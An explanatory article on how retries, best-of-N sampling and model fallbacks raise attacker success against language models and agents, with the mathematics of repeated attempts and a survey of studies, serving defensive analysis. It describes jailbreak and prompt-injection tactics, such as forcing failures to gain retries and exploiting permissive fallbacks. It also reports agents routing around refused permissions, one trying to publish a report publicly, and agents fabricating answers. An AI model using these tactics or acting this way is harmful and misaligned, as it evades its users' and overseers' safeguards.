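# How retries, resampling and best-of-N sampling raise attacker success against stochastic models

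## Why systems try again, and what an attacker gains from it

Retries, resampling and best-of-N sampling all give a language model more than one attempt at the same task. Developers use them because models and the software around them often fail for temporary reasons, so a second attempt succeeds. Repetition can also help an attacker, who often needs only one success. A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times may comply the hundredth time.

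The problem is worse for agents, which are programs in which a language model plans, calls tools such as a database or an email account, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers commonly set some of these steps to retry automatically, and a bad answer can become an action, such as a payment or a deleted file.

### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A part of the program called the decoder then picks one token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities.

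*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support agent that has just read a message about a refund. Its next token can be one of four actions: look up the order (63.7% likely), escalate the case (20.2%), ask a clarifying question (14.2%) or deny the request (1.9%). A decoder that always picks the most likely token would look up the order every time, while one that samples would deny the refund in about one run out of fifty on the same message. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so one unlikely token can lead to a different tool call, which can change the result and the agent's later decision.

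Temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. The program divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a denial to about 0.1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 7.9%. The conversion never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although some decoders discard the least likely tokens before drawing. An attacker is mostly interested in the outputs that a model rarely produces.

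At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often does not. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

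The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning.

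Thinking Machines removed the variation by fixing the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix made generation slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Even without the fix, outputs vary less at temperature zero than under ordinary sampling, because they start to diverge only where two tokens nearly tie. This variation is therefore probably less useful to an attacker waiting for a very unlikely output.

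Many developers cannot set the temperature to zero, so they have to accept answers that vary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer sets the temperature to anything but its default. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted a similar error message stating that the model accepts only the default of 1.

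### Three reliability habits

Retrying is much older than language models. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide by an Amazon engineer in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the usual reason for it: large systems seldom fail all at once and many faults clear within moments, so sending the same request again often works. A retry loop is program logic that runs a step again after a detected failure, up to a set limit. If a shopping agent asks a warehouse database whether an item is in stock and the connection drops, the loop repeats the query, and the customer never learns that anything went wrong. The limit is typically small. *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives a default of two retries, or three attempts in all. AWS also restricts automatic retries to errors that are plausibly transient.

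Even small retry limits can multiply when services call one another in a chain. If five services each make three tries, the database at the end can receive 243 requests for one customer request. Amazon's guide treats this as a load problem, but this multiplication also means that a developer who sets one layer's limit to three may not know how many attempts the whole system makes. The guide also warns about side effects, since a call that appears to have failed may already have moved money, and a retry does not undo that.

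Resampling means drawing a new output from the model for the same input. Systems usually do this because something is wrong with the first output. For example, if an agent must write each tool call in a strict format and leaves out a bracket, the program discards the output and sends the same input again, relying on chance to produce a valid one.

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N outputs and keeps the best. OpenAI added this to its coding agent, Codex, which produces several solutions to one task and lets the user pick, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. A program can also pick. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes agents that simulate several courses of action, score them, and carry out only the highest-scoring one. On tau-bench, a set of customer-service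 tasks, the model GPT-5.4 completed 52.4% of tasks with one simulated run and 78.7% with a choice of 16. On AppWorld, another benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 52.3% to 65.3%.

An attacker can use best-of-N sampling as a search method: draw many outputs and keep the one that breaks the rules.

### What counts as a successful attack

The two kinds of attack that matter here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the agent from its user's task, and the user is usually the victim. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces this vulnerability to the way agents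 generally merge trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input.

An attempt is one complete run of the target on one input, ending in success or failure for the attacker. The judge is the program or person that decides which. Judges can make mistakes: Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, warns that a model may answer an injection with an invented list of its "previous instructions", which looks like a real leak. Each additional attempt gives another chance for such a false alarm.

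The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves in one attempt. ASR@N is the share achieved in at least one of N attempts. *LoopTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks that keep agents from finishing their work, reports ASR@N as a cumulative success rate.

CAISI's own test shows why ASR@N needs a separate measurement. Its staff tried five injection tasks against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57%, and it rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had the same 57% chance on every attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to practically 100%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance of success. An average over goals can hide large differences in the per-attempt probability, which is the chance that a single attempt at one particular goal succeeds.

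Selvi compares testing a language model with testing for SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query. A database responds the same way each time it gets the same query, so a failed test is evidence that the attack doesn't work. A language model's response can vary, so planted text that fails once may work when the tester tries it again.

### Chance faults, deliberate faults and silent ones

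A benign fault arises by chance, while an adversarial fault is an error that someone provokes by choosing the component's input. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) covers only benign faults, such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed outputs. The distinction matters a great deal for a retry loop because a dropped connection has often recovered by the second attempt, but a web page with hostile instructions still contains them. The page's author may also have chosen the wording because it sometimes works.

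Retrying does not always clear benign faults either, because it cannot fix a permanent one. Iannillo and colleagues classified failure reports from 1,774 public projects that supply tools to agents. About 91% of the failures they profiled were permanent and fewer than 1% were transient. Such reports exaggerate the share of permanent faults, because people tend to report what they can reproduce.

A retry loop also reacts only to failures that the system detects, and in a silent failure the system accepts a wrong or hostile result as normal. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. When a tool refused access outright, the agents admitted failure in 78% of runs. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, they gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs. In 91% of the runs with partial or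 garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, because there was no error to prompt a retry.

Stronger models have the same weakness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three frontier models on silent tool faults and found that, with no guard in place, they gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of the faulted runs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 such incidents in one working agent system, each of which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

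A successful prompt injection usually raises no error, because the agent makes a valid tool call and the tool responds as usual. When an injection fails, a safety check that screens inputs or outputs may stop the run, or the model may refuse and return something the program cannot use. If the developer has set the retry loop to treat these as temporary errors, it runs the step again with the hostile text still in place. The loop then repeats failed attacks and accepts the first one that succeeds. Often, though, the agent ignores the planted text and finishes its job, so the attacker gets no second attempt.

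### The same arithmetic, for and against

Suppose a step fails by chance 10% of the time and a loop allows three attempts. All three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Two retries therefore cut the failures users see from one run in ten to one in a thousand.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A tester who tried it only once would have a 99% chance of recording a failure.

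Both calculations give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is what the developer wants in the first case and the attacker wants in the second. Both also assume that the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. A permanent fault breaks this assumption in the first case, as does an attack that never works on the model in the second. Three attempts raise the 1% attack's chance of success only to about 3%, so an attacker needs more attempts than an ordinary retry loop provides to reach 63%.

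Repeated attempts may come from the attacker, who can send the input again. CAISI states that repetition is worthwhile if each attempt costs little. Software can also resend the input. *AgentWorm* (2026), which studies an attack that spreads from agent to agent, reports that the attack's automatic retries raised infection rates on most of the models tested. Those retries took place within a continuing conversation, so they were not independent draws like those in the calculation.

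The target system may also supply the repeated attempts by retrying on hostile content, so the attacker needs to plant the text only once. A per-user request limit would not catch this, since the repeated calls come from the system itself.

An attacker can also gain many attempts without any retries if many agents read the same page. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one does is again 63%. This mainly helps an attacker who will take any mailbox, rather than one who is after a particular person. The evidence here is less direct. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that systems of several agents were at greater risk from planted text than single agents, but those agents were working together, not reading a page separately for different people.

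Developers chose their retry limits and selection rules with the 10% fault in mind. The 1% attack may be able to exploit them, depending on details that the reliability calculation leaves out, such as whether the hostile input reaches every attempt, which outcomes trigger another attempt, and whether a single success is enough to do the damage.

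## The mathematics of repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for an attack that works 1% of the time covered a single goal. Evaluations usually report ASR@N over a set of goals, some much harder than others, and the curve for a set has a different shape.

### One goal

Let p be the per-attempt probability for one goal. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

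1 − (1 − p)^N

Each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. An attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. That means 7 and 29 attempts when p = 0.1, and roughly 700 and 3,000 when p = 0.001.

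The chance that every attempt fails drops quickly once N is well past 1/p. If a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 (p = 0.001), that chance is 37% after 1,000 independent attempts, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000, so the model gives almost no protection against an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts.

### Two groups of goals

Suppose half the goals in a test set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The average is 5.05%, so a tester who tries each goal once should see an ASR of about 5%. Putting 5.05% into the formula for one goal gives a 99.4% chance of success in 100 attempts.

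The true figure after 100 attempts is about 55%, the average of the attacker's success rates of practically 100% on the easy goals and 9.5% on the hard ones.

| Attempts per goal | Formula applied to the average p | True ASR@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Averaging the probabilities before applying the formula overestimates ASR@N whenever N is above 1 and p varies between goals (a case of Jensen's inequality). Extra attempts at an easy goal add nothing once one has succeeded, and they can't make up for failures on a hard goal.

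ASR in one attempt does not determine ASR@N. If every goal had p = 5.05%, an attacker who made 100 attempts per goal would succeed on 99.4% of them. If 5.05% of the goals always succeeded and the rest never did, ASR@N would stay at 5.05% however many attempts the attacker made. A tester who made one attempt per goal would expect to measure an ASR of 5.05% in both cases.

The formula with the average p applies to an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt, a case Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Each attempt then has the same overall chance of success, so in the example the attacker has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request, and doesn't know which group it belongs to,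 has a 55% chance of getting it in the same number of attempts.

### From exponentials to a power law

With only two groups, the curve eventually becomes exponential again. After a few thousand attempts only hard goals are left, and the failure rate (the share of goals on which every attempt has failed) is half of 0.999^N. Real test sets contain many levels of difficulty, and their failure rates often fall more slowly, as a power law. Under a power law, the failure rate is divided by the same number each time N is multiplied by ten, rather than each time a fixed number of attempts is added, as in an exponential.

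In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues) reported a power law of this kind for repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues) reported one for jailbreaks. This was puzzling because the failure rate on each individual problem or jailbreak goal should fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that averaging these exponentials produces a power law if enough of the goals have p close to zero.

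To see why, let f(p) be the density of p, which is roughly a smoothed histogram of the per-attempt probabilities across the goals. The failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^N over that histogram:

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, (1 − p)^N is practically zero unless p is tiny, so only the left edge of the histogram matters. Suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately C p^(a−1), where C and a are positive constants. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation from here. Replace (1 − p)^N with e^(−Np) and change the variable to u = Np. A factor of N^(−a) comes out of the integral, and what is left no longer depends on N:

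1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−a) ∫₀^∞ u^(a−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(a) N^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!). The failure rate therefore follows a power law with exponent a.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, including that no block of goals has p exactly zero, a power law with exponent a can arise only if the density behaves like p^(a−1) near zero.

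After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on goals whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N and probably failed on those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of goals with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, so does the failure rate. For exponents between 0 and 1, this estimate is within about 13% of the exact large-N result.

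In the simplest example, the goals' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The integral then gives a failure rate of exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with exponent 1. After ten attempts, the attacker has still failed on one goal in eleven. If every goal had p = 0.5, the same average, the attacker would have failed on fewer than one in a thousand.

If no goal has p below some minimum, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers an intermediate case, where the density extends to zero but thins out extremely fast as p approaches it, and shows that the failure rate falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an exception in the jailbreaking data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which the attack broke on every goal within the allotted attempts.

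Every finite set of prompts has a minimum per-attempt success probability. Biroli (2026) points out in *Escaping Alignment* that a curve measured on such a set should therefore eventually become exponential, at a rate that depends on the hardest prompts. A power law can describe the set only over a limited range of N.

### The same law for mathematics problems

The derivation also applies to goals that aren't harmful. In the mathematics experiments, p is the chance that a model solves a given problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is the same quantity as ASR@N, with a correct answer counted as a success.

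Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws to results from seven open models of different sizes in the Pythia family, on 128 problems with 10,000 attempts per problem. The exponent rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. With those exponents, halving the number of unsolved problems eventually takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. The exponents for text jailbreaks were similar, ranging from 0.26 to 0.49.

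The paper suggests two ordinary reasons for the similarity between jailbreaking and mathematics: people who build benchmarks choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a neat pattern when they find one. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that the two have much in common inside the model, and the exponent partly depends on who chose the goals. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted values apply to one combination of goals, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

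### The Beta distribution

To turn the theorem into numbers, one has to choose a shape for f(p). Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already used it for mathematics and coding problems. Its density is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1)

The parameter a controls the density near the left edge, where the hard goals are, and b controls how quickly it falls towards the easy end. The average p is a/(a + b).

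This choice makes the integral easy. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, which gives another Beta curve with a known area. The exact result is

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b+N)/Γ(a+b+N)]

For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−a), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] N^(−a)

The values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, a = 0.4 and b = 4, make a good worked example. The average p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so the failure rate is about 1.69 divided by N^0.4. At N = 1,000, N^0.4 is 15.8, and the failure rate is 10.7%.

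| N | ASR@N, approximate | ASR@N, exact | Failure rate, exact | −log(ASR@N), exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 41% | 0.593 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 73% | 74% | 0.264 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 89% | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 96% | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The approximation is poor at N = 10 and good from N = 100 onwards. Feng and colleagues also give a correction for small N, which replaces N with N + b + (a − 1)/2. In this example, the correction adds 3.7 to N and raises the estimate at N = 10 to 41%.

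The first 100 attempts raise the attacker's success rate from 9% to 74%, and the next 9,900 add only 22 percentage points. Each halving of the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as many attempts. But for a single goal, each halving of the chance that every attempt fails takes the same number of extra attempts.

The reason is that the easy goals drop out early. Under the Beta distribution, if j attempts at a goal have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is a/(a + b + j). In the example, this chance is 9.1% for the first attempt, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because a goal still unmet after 1,000 attempts is likely to be a hard one, not because the model has become more resistant.

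This is also why the exponent contains a but not b. Once N is large, the goals still unbroken all come from the left edge of the distribution, and b affects only the constant in front. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of their data even the easiest goals had a p of only 0.1 or 0.01, so they rescaled the distribution to end at a maximum below 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the same scaled Beta. If the distribution is squeezed to a tenth of its width, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same ASR@N, but the exponent stays the same.

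When a is small, attacker success rises slowly with repeated attempts, because many goals have p near zero. In one passage, Feng and colleagues state the opposite, that risk grows rapidly when a is small. This contradicts their formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target, which raises a number greater than 1 to the power 1/a, so the required number of attempts grows as a shrinks.

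The Beta distribution is convenient, but real goals may not follow it. Biroli prefers a log-normal distribution, under which the exponent increases slowly as N grows.

### The fitted form

The formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their jailbreaking data looks slightly different:

−log(ASR@N) = c N^(−k)

The logarithm is natural, and c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every goal and grows as ASR@N falls.

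This form agrees with the Beta result only when ASR@N is near 1. If the failure rate is x, then −log(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, and for small x the later terms are negligible. Then c matches Γ(a+b)/Γ(b) and k matches a. In the table above, the last two columns differ by 2% at N = 10,000, by 16% at N = 100 and by 52% at N = 10.

A researcher who plots −log(ASR@N) on logarithmic axes at small N may therefore estimate the wrong exponent, because a few points can look like a straight line even though the slope changes at larger N. In the example, the true exponent is 0.4, but the line through N = 10 and N = 100 gives 0.47. Between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the slope is 0.41.

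### What the formulas assume

All of these results assume that attempts at the same goal are independent and that p stays the same throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each mathematics problem and each jailbreak goal separately and found that every curve was exponential, as expected if attempts are independent. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because they estimated each curve from the number of successes among all attempts at that problem or goal, and that calculation produces a nearly exponential curve even if the successes came in clusters. They also acknowledge that "independent attempts" is not quite accurate for the jailbreaking data, where the attack ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. They expect this to have only a small effect on their results.

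Treating the per-attempt success probability p as fixed assumes that neither the attacker nor the provider adapts. An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt in response to earlier failures, can raise p, while a provider who suspends the account after 50 refusals reduces it to zero. Random rewording keeps p fixed if the attacker draws every new wording in the same way, and p is then an average over wordings.

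If p is exactly zero for some goals, for instance because a filter always blocks them, ASR@N levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues handle this case by multiplying their formula by the share of goals that can be broken. Testing can't easily identify the unbreakable goals. A goal with p = 3% still has about a 5% chance of being refused 100 times in a row, so 100 straight refusals don't show that p is zero, or even below 1%.

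The formulas also assume that one success is enough for the attacker and that the judge is right. One success is not enough if, for example, the system takes a majority vote over several outputs. If the judge wrongly reports success on one in 1,000 failed attempts, after 1,000 attempts per goal it will have reported success on about 63% of the goals that the attacker never achieved.

### When attempts are copies

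If a system stores its answer and returns the same one whenever the same input arrives, a hundred attempts with that input have the same chance of success, p, as one attempt. The same is true of a model that runs at temperature zero with the rounding variation removed, as long as the attacker doesn't change the input.

Partial copying is more common. Biroli separates two ways of spending a budget: drawing N variations of a prompt, and drawing M outputs from each variation. The outputs of one variation share the same p, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The probability of at least one success on a given goal is

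1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

Suppose that 2% of the variations work half the time and the other 98% never work. A random attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker with 100 attempts can divide them up in different ways:

| Variations | Outputs from each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 2% |

With a single variation, the attacker's success depends almost entirely on whether it is one of the 2% that work. For a fixed number of attempts, new variations are never worse than repeats, although repeats may still be worthwhile if they require fewer resources.

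A common shortcut is to replace N with an "effective number" of attempts, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. This number equals N when the attempts are independent and 1 when they always have the same outcome. With ρ = 0.1, it stays below 10 however large N becomes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for the variance of the share of attempts that succeed, which measures how precisely a tester can estimate a success rate. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the formula to the chance of at least one success and calls this use a crude heuristic.

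The effective-number shortcut can be badly wrong for security purposes. With p = 1%, N = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of attempts is about 9, which gives an estimated 9% chance of success. But if a system returns copies of one response in 10% of sessions and independent draws in the other 90%, the correlation between any two attempts is also 0.1, and the attacker's chance is 57%. A tester who relied on the shortcut would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six.

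Copying can also be hard to distinguish from variation in difficulty. Levi tried a second model, in which all problems are equally hard but each new attempt adds less than the one before. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent one, where κ is a constant. With κ = 1, a thousand attempts are worth about 7.5 independent ones. For large numbers of attempts, this model fit the results on mathematics and coding problems well, as the Beta model had.

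If the goals vary in difficulty, more attempts at a hard goal will eventually work, but if the attempts are near-copies, the attacker does better to change the prompt. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by running several batches of attempts at the same goal. Independent attempts spread their successes across the batches roughly as coin flips would, while near-copies produce no successes in most batches and many in a few.

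## Retrying, voting and selecting: which rules help the attacker

The formulas so far gave the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. A real system may not make all N attempts, and one hostile output may not be enough. A retry loop stops at the first result it accepts, a voting system follows the majority, and a selection system acts on the output with the highest score. The same attack can succeed often under one of these rules and rarely under another. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, not measured.

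### Retry loops

Suppose an agent reads a page where an attacker has planted instructions. Each attempt ends in one of three ways: the agent obeys the attacker and the system accepts the result (probability a), the agent does the user's task properly (probability s), or the system detects a failure and tries again (probability f). These probabilities add up to 1, and a no longer stands for the Beta parameter. Assume that attempts are independent and the probabilities stay the same.

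For the attack to succeed on the third attempt, the first two must end in detected failures, which has probability f × f × a. With at most R attempts, the attacker's total chance is

a + fa + f²a + … + f^(R−1)a = a(1 − f^R)/(1 − f)

Replacing a with s gives the chance of a clean completion. Retries therefore multiply both chances by the same factor, (1 − f^R)/(1 − f), which never exceeds 1/(1 − f).

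If each attempt has a 2% chance of attacker success (a = 0.02), an 8% chance of clean completion (s = 0.08) and a 90% chance of failure (f = 0.90), allowing up to ten attempts multiplies the first two chances by 6.5. The attacker's chance rises to 13% and the chance of a clean completion to 52%, while the other 35% of runs fail all ten times. With up to three attempts, the attacker's chance is 5.4%.

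One in five accepted results is hostile, however many attempts the loop allows. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for a system that draws N answers and submits one at random from those a checker accepts. More draws make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

That share is constant only for a single page. An agent reads many pages, and those that need several attempts are more likely to be hostile. Suppose one page in 100 has the probabilities above, and the other 99 fail by chance on 10% of attempts and otherwise give a clean result. A result that the loop accepts on the first attempt then has a 0.02% chance of being an attack, compared with 1.7% on the third and 18% on the fifth. A developer could reasonably check results from later attempts more closely.

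The same thing happens with ordinary mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an accepted answer to a mathematics problem is more likely to be wrong when the model passed the check only after many failed tries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled 200 programs for each coding problem, accepted the first that passed basic tests, and then tested it more thoroughly. When they included a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing.

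### Retrying errors and retrying blocks

The example treats every detected failure alike. Suppose that f = 0.90 is made up of ordinary errors, such as dropped connections (0.10), and security blocks, where the model refuses or a safety check stops the run (0.80). The developer can then choose which of the two to retry:

| What the loop retries, up to ten attempts | Attack succeeds | Clean completion | No result |
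|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt) | 2.0% | 8.0% | 90% |
| Errors only | 2.2% | 8.9% | 89% |
| Blocks only | 8.9% | 36% | 55% |
| Errors and blocks | 13% | 52% | 35% |

Retrying ordinary errors adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success. Most of the increase comes from retrying blocks, partly because blocks are so common in this example. They will often be common on hostile pages if the safety check is reasonably good. A block is also evidence that something on the page is hostile, whereas a dropped connection reveals little about the page.

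Stopping on a block also loses clean completions. If the task doesn't depend on the flagged page, the program can drop the page and carry on. The attacker's chance then stays at about 2.2%, and most of the other runs can still finish.

Programs differ in how they distinguish errors from blocks. LogicGrid's *Retry policies*, the documentation of a small framework for building agents, describes a loop that asks the model again if its answer isn't in the required data format, up to three times by default. A refusal in plain prose isn't in that format either, so the loop would treat it as a formatting mistake.

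Some systems respond to a failed request by sending it to a different model, called a fallback. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Its *Model Fallbacks* lists moderation flags, along with downtime and rate limits, as errors that trigger the next model by default. An attacker then needs to get past only the most permissive model on the list. If an attack has a 1% chance of success against each of two models and a 20% chance against a third, its chance of succeeding against at least one of the three is 22%, assuming independence. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate fallback lists for content-policy violations and general errors, so a developer can treat them differently.

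Fallbacks on Anthropic's platform are almost the opposite of the stop-on-block rule. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a safety check declines comes back as a normal response marked as a refusal, so a loop that reacts only to error codes would not retry it. But developers can turn on a fallback that sends the request to another Claude model, and it is triggered only by such a refusal, not by rate limits or server errors.

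There is a reasonable case for this. Harmless work sometimes sets off the checks. By default, Anthropic chooses the second model according to the type of risk. That model may be less capable, which should make any harmful answer it gives less useful. Some types of risk have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, which is meant to make large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards more expensive.

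The choice also affects test results. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has one ready-made agent that retries a refusal three times by default and another that doesn't retry, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. A tester who switches between them could measure different attack success rates for the same model and attack.

### Agents that keep trying

Even if a developer removes blocks from the retry loop, the agent may still retry, because it receives the error and can make the same call again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks tool calls against formal rules. When the system denied calls without explanation, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under tightened security settings, runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5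 denied operations, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a system privilege.

These agents were trying to finish their tasks, with no attacker involved. An agent may look for another route as well as repeat the call. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one user described refusing several permission requests and then watching the agent carry on with a different approach. The user said they could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

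Explaining why a call was blocked can help an honest agent. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, feedback about the missing requirement cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 across all models. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. In the formula, feedback raises s on the next attempt. It might also raise a, since an agent following planted instructions gets the same explanation of what to change.

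*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after a defence called AttriGuard blocked a tool call. The agent went on to complete the action the user had authorised after 12 of 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine incorrect ones. The samples are small, but they show that letting an agent continue after a block doesn't always help the attacker.

A common compromise is to let the agent revise a blocked call a limited number of times. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one such system, which sends feedback after each block and, once the retries run out, blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

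The attacker gains less from those extra tries if the safety check gives the same verdict each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. If every new proposal had an independent 11% chance of passing, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of three passes. The chance is probably lower if the agent repeats the same command, because the check is likely to give the same verdict. A reworded command may be more likely to pass than an exact repeat.

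### Attackers who cause the failures

The retry loop ends when the model completes the task cleanly. Suppose that on each attempt the attack succeeds with probability a = 0.02, the model completes the task cleanly with probability s = 0.88, and the attempt fails and triggers a retry with probability f = 0.10. Allowing up to ten attempts then gives the attacker a 2.2% chance of success, hardly better than the 2% chance from a single attempt.

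An attacker who can turn clean completions into detected failures gets more tries. If 80 of those 88 percentage points become failures, s falls to 0.08, f rises to 0.90, and the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts rises to 13%, as in the first example. If all 88 points become failures, it rises to 18%. With unlimited retries, the attack would then always succeed eventually, because no clean result would end the loop first.

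To do this, the attacker needs some control over a website or tool that the agent uses, and has to make the clean attempts fail without disrupting the ones where the attack succeeds. That is harder than planting text. It also works only if the loop retries the kind of failure the attacker can cause. A loop that retries ordinary errors is still exposed even if it doesn't retry blocks, because the attacker can cause those errors.

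A failure can also change what the agent does next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found that attackers can exploit agents' readiness to act on error reports, and that multi-agent systems sometimes found another way to run harmful code after one agent had refused. Something similar can happen without an attacker. In a case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude Code tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but a safety check blocked it.

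An attacker who never gets a harmful action through can still run up costs. The attacks in *LoopTrap* made agents take two to four times as many steps as usual.

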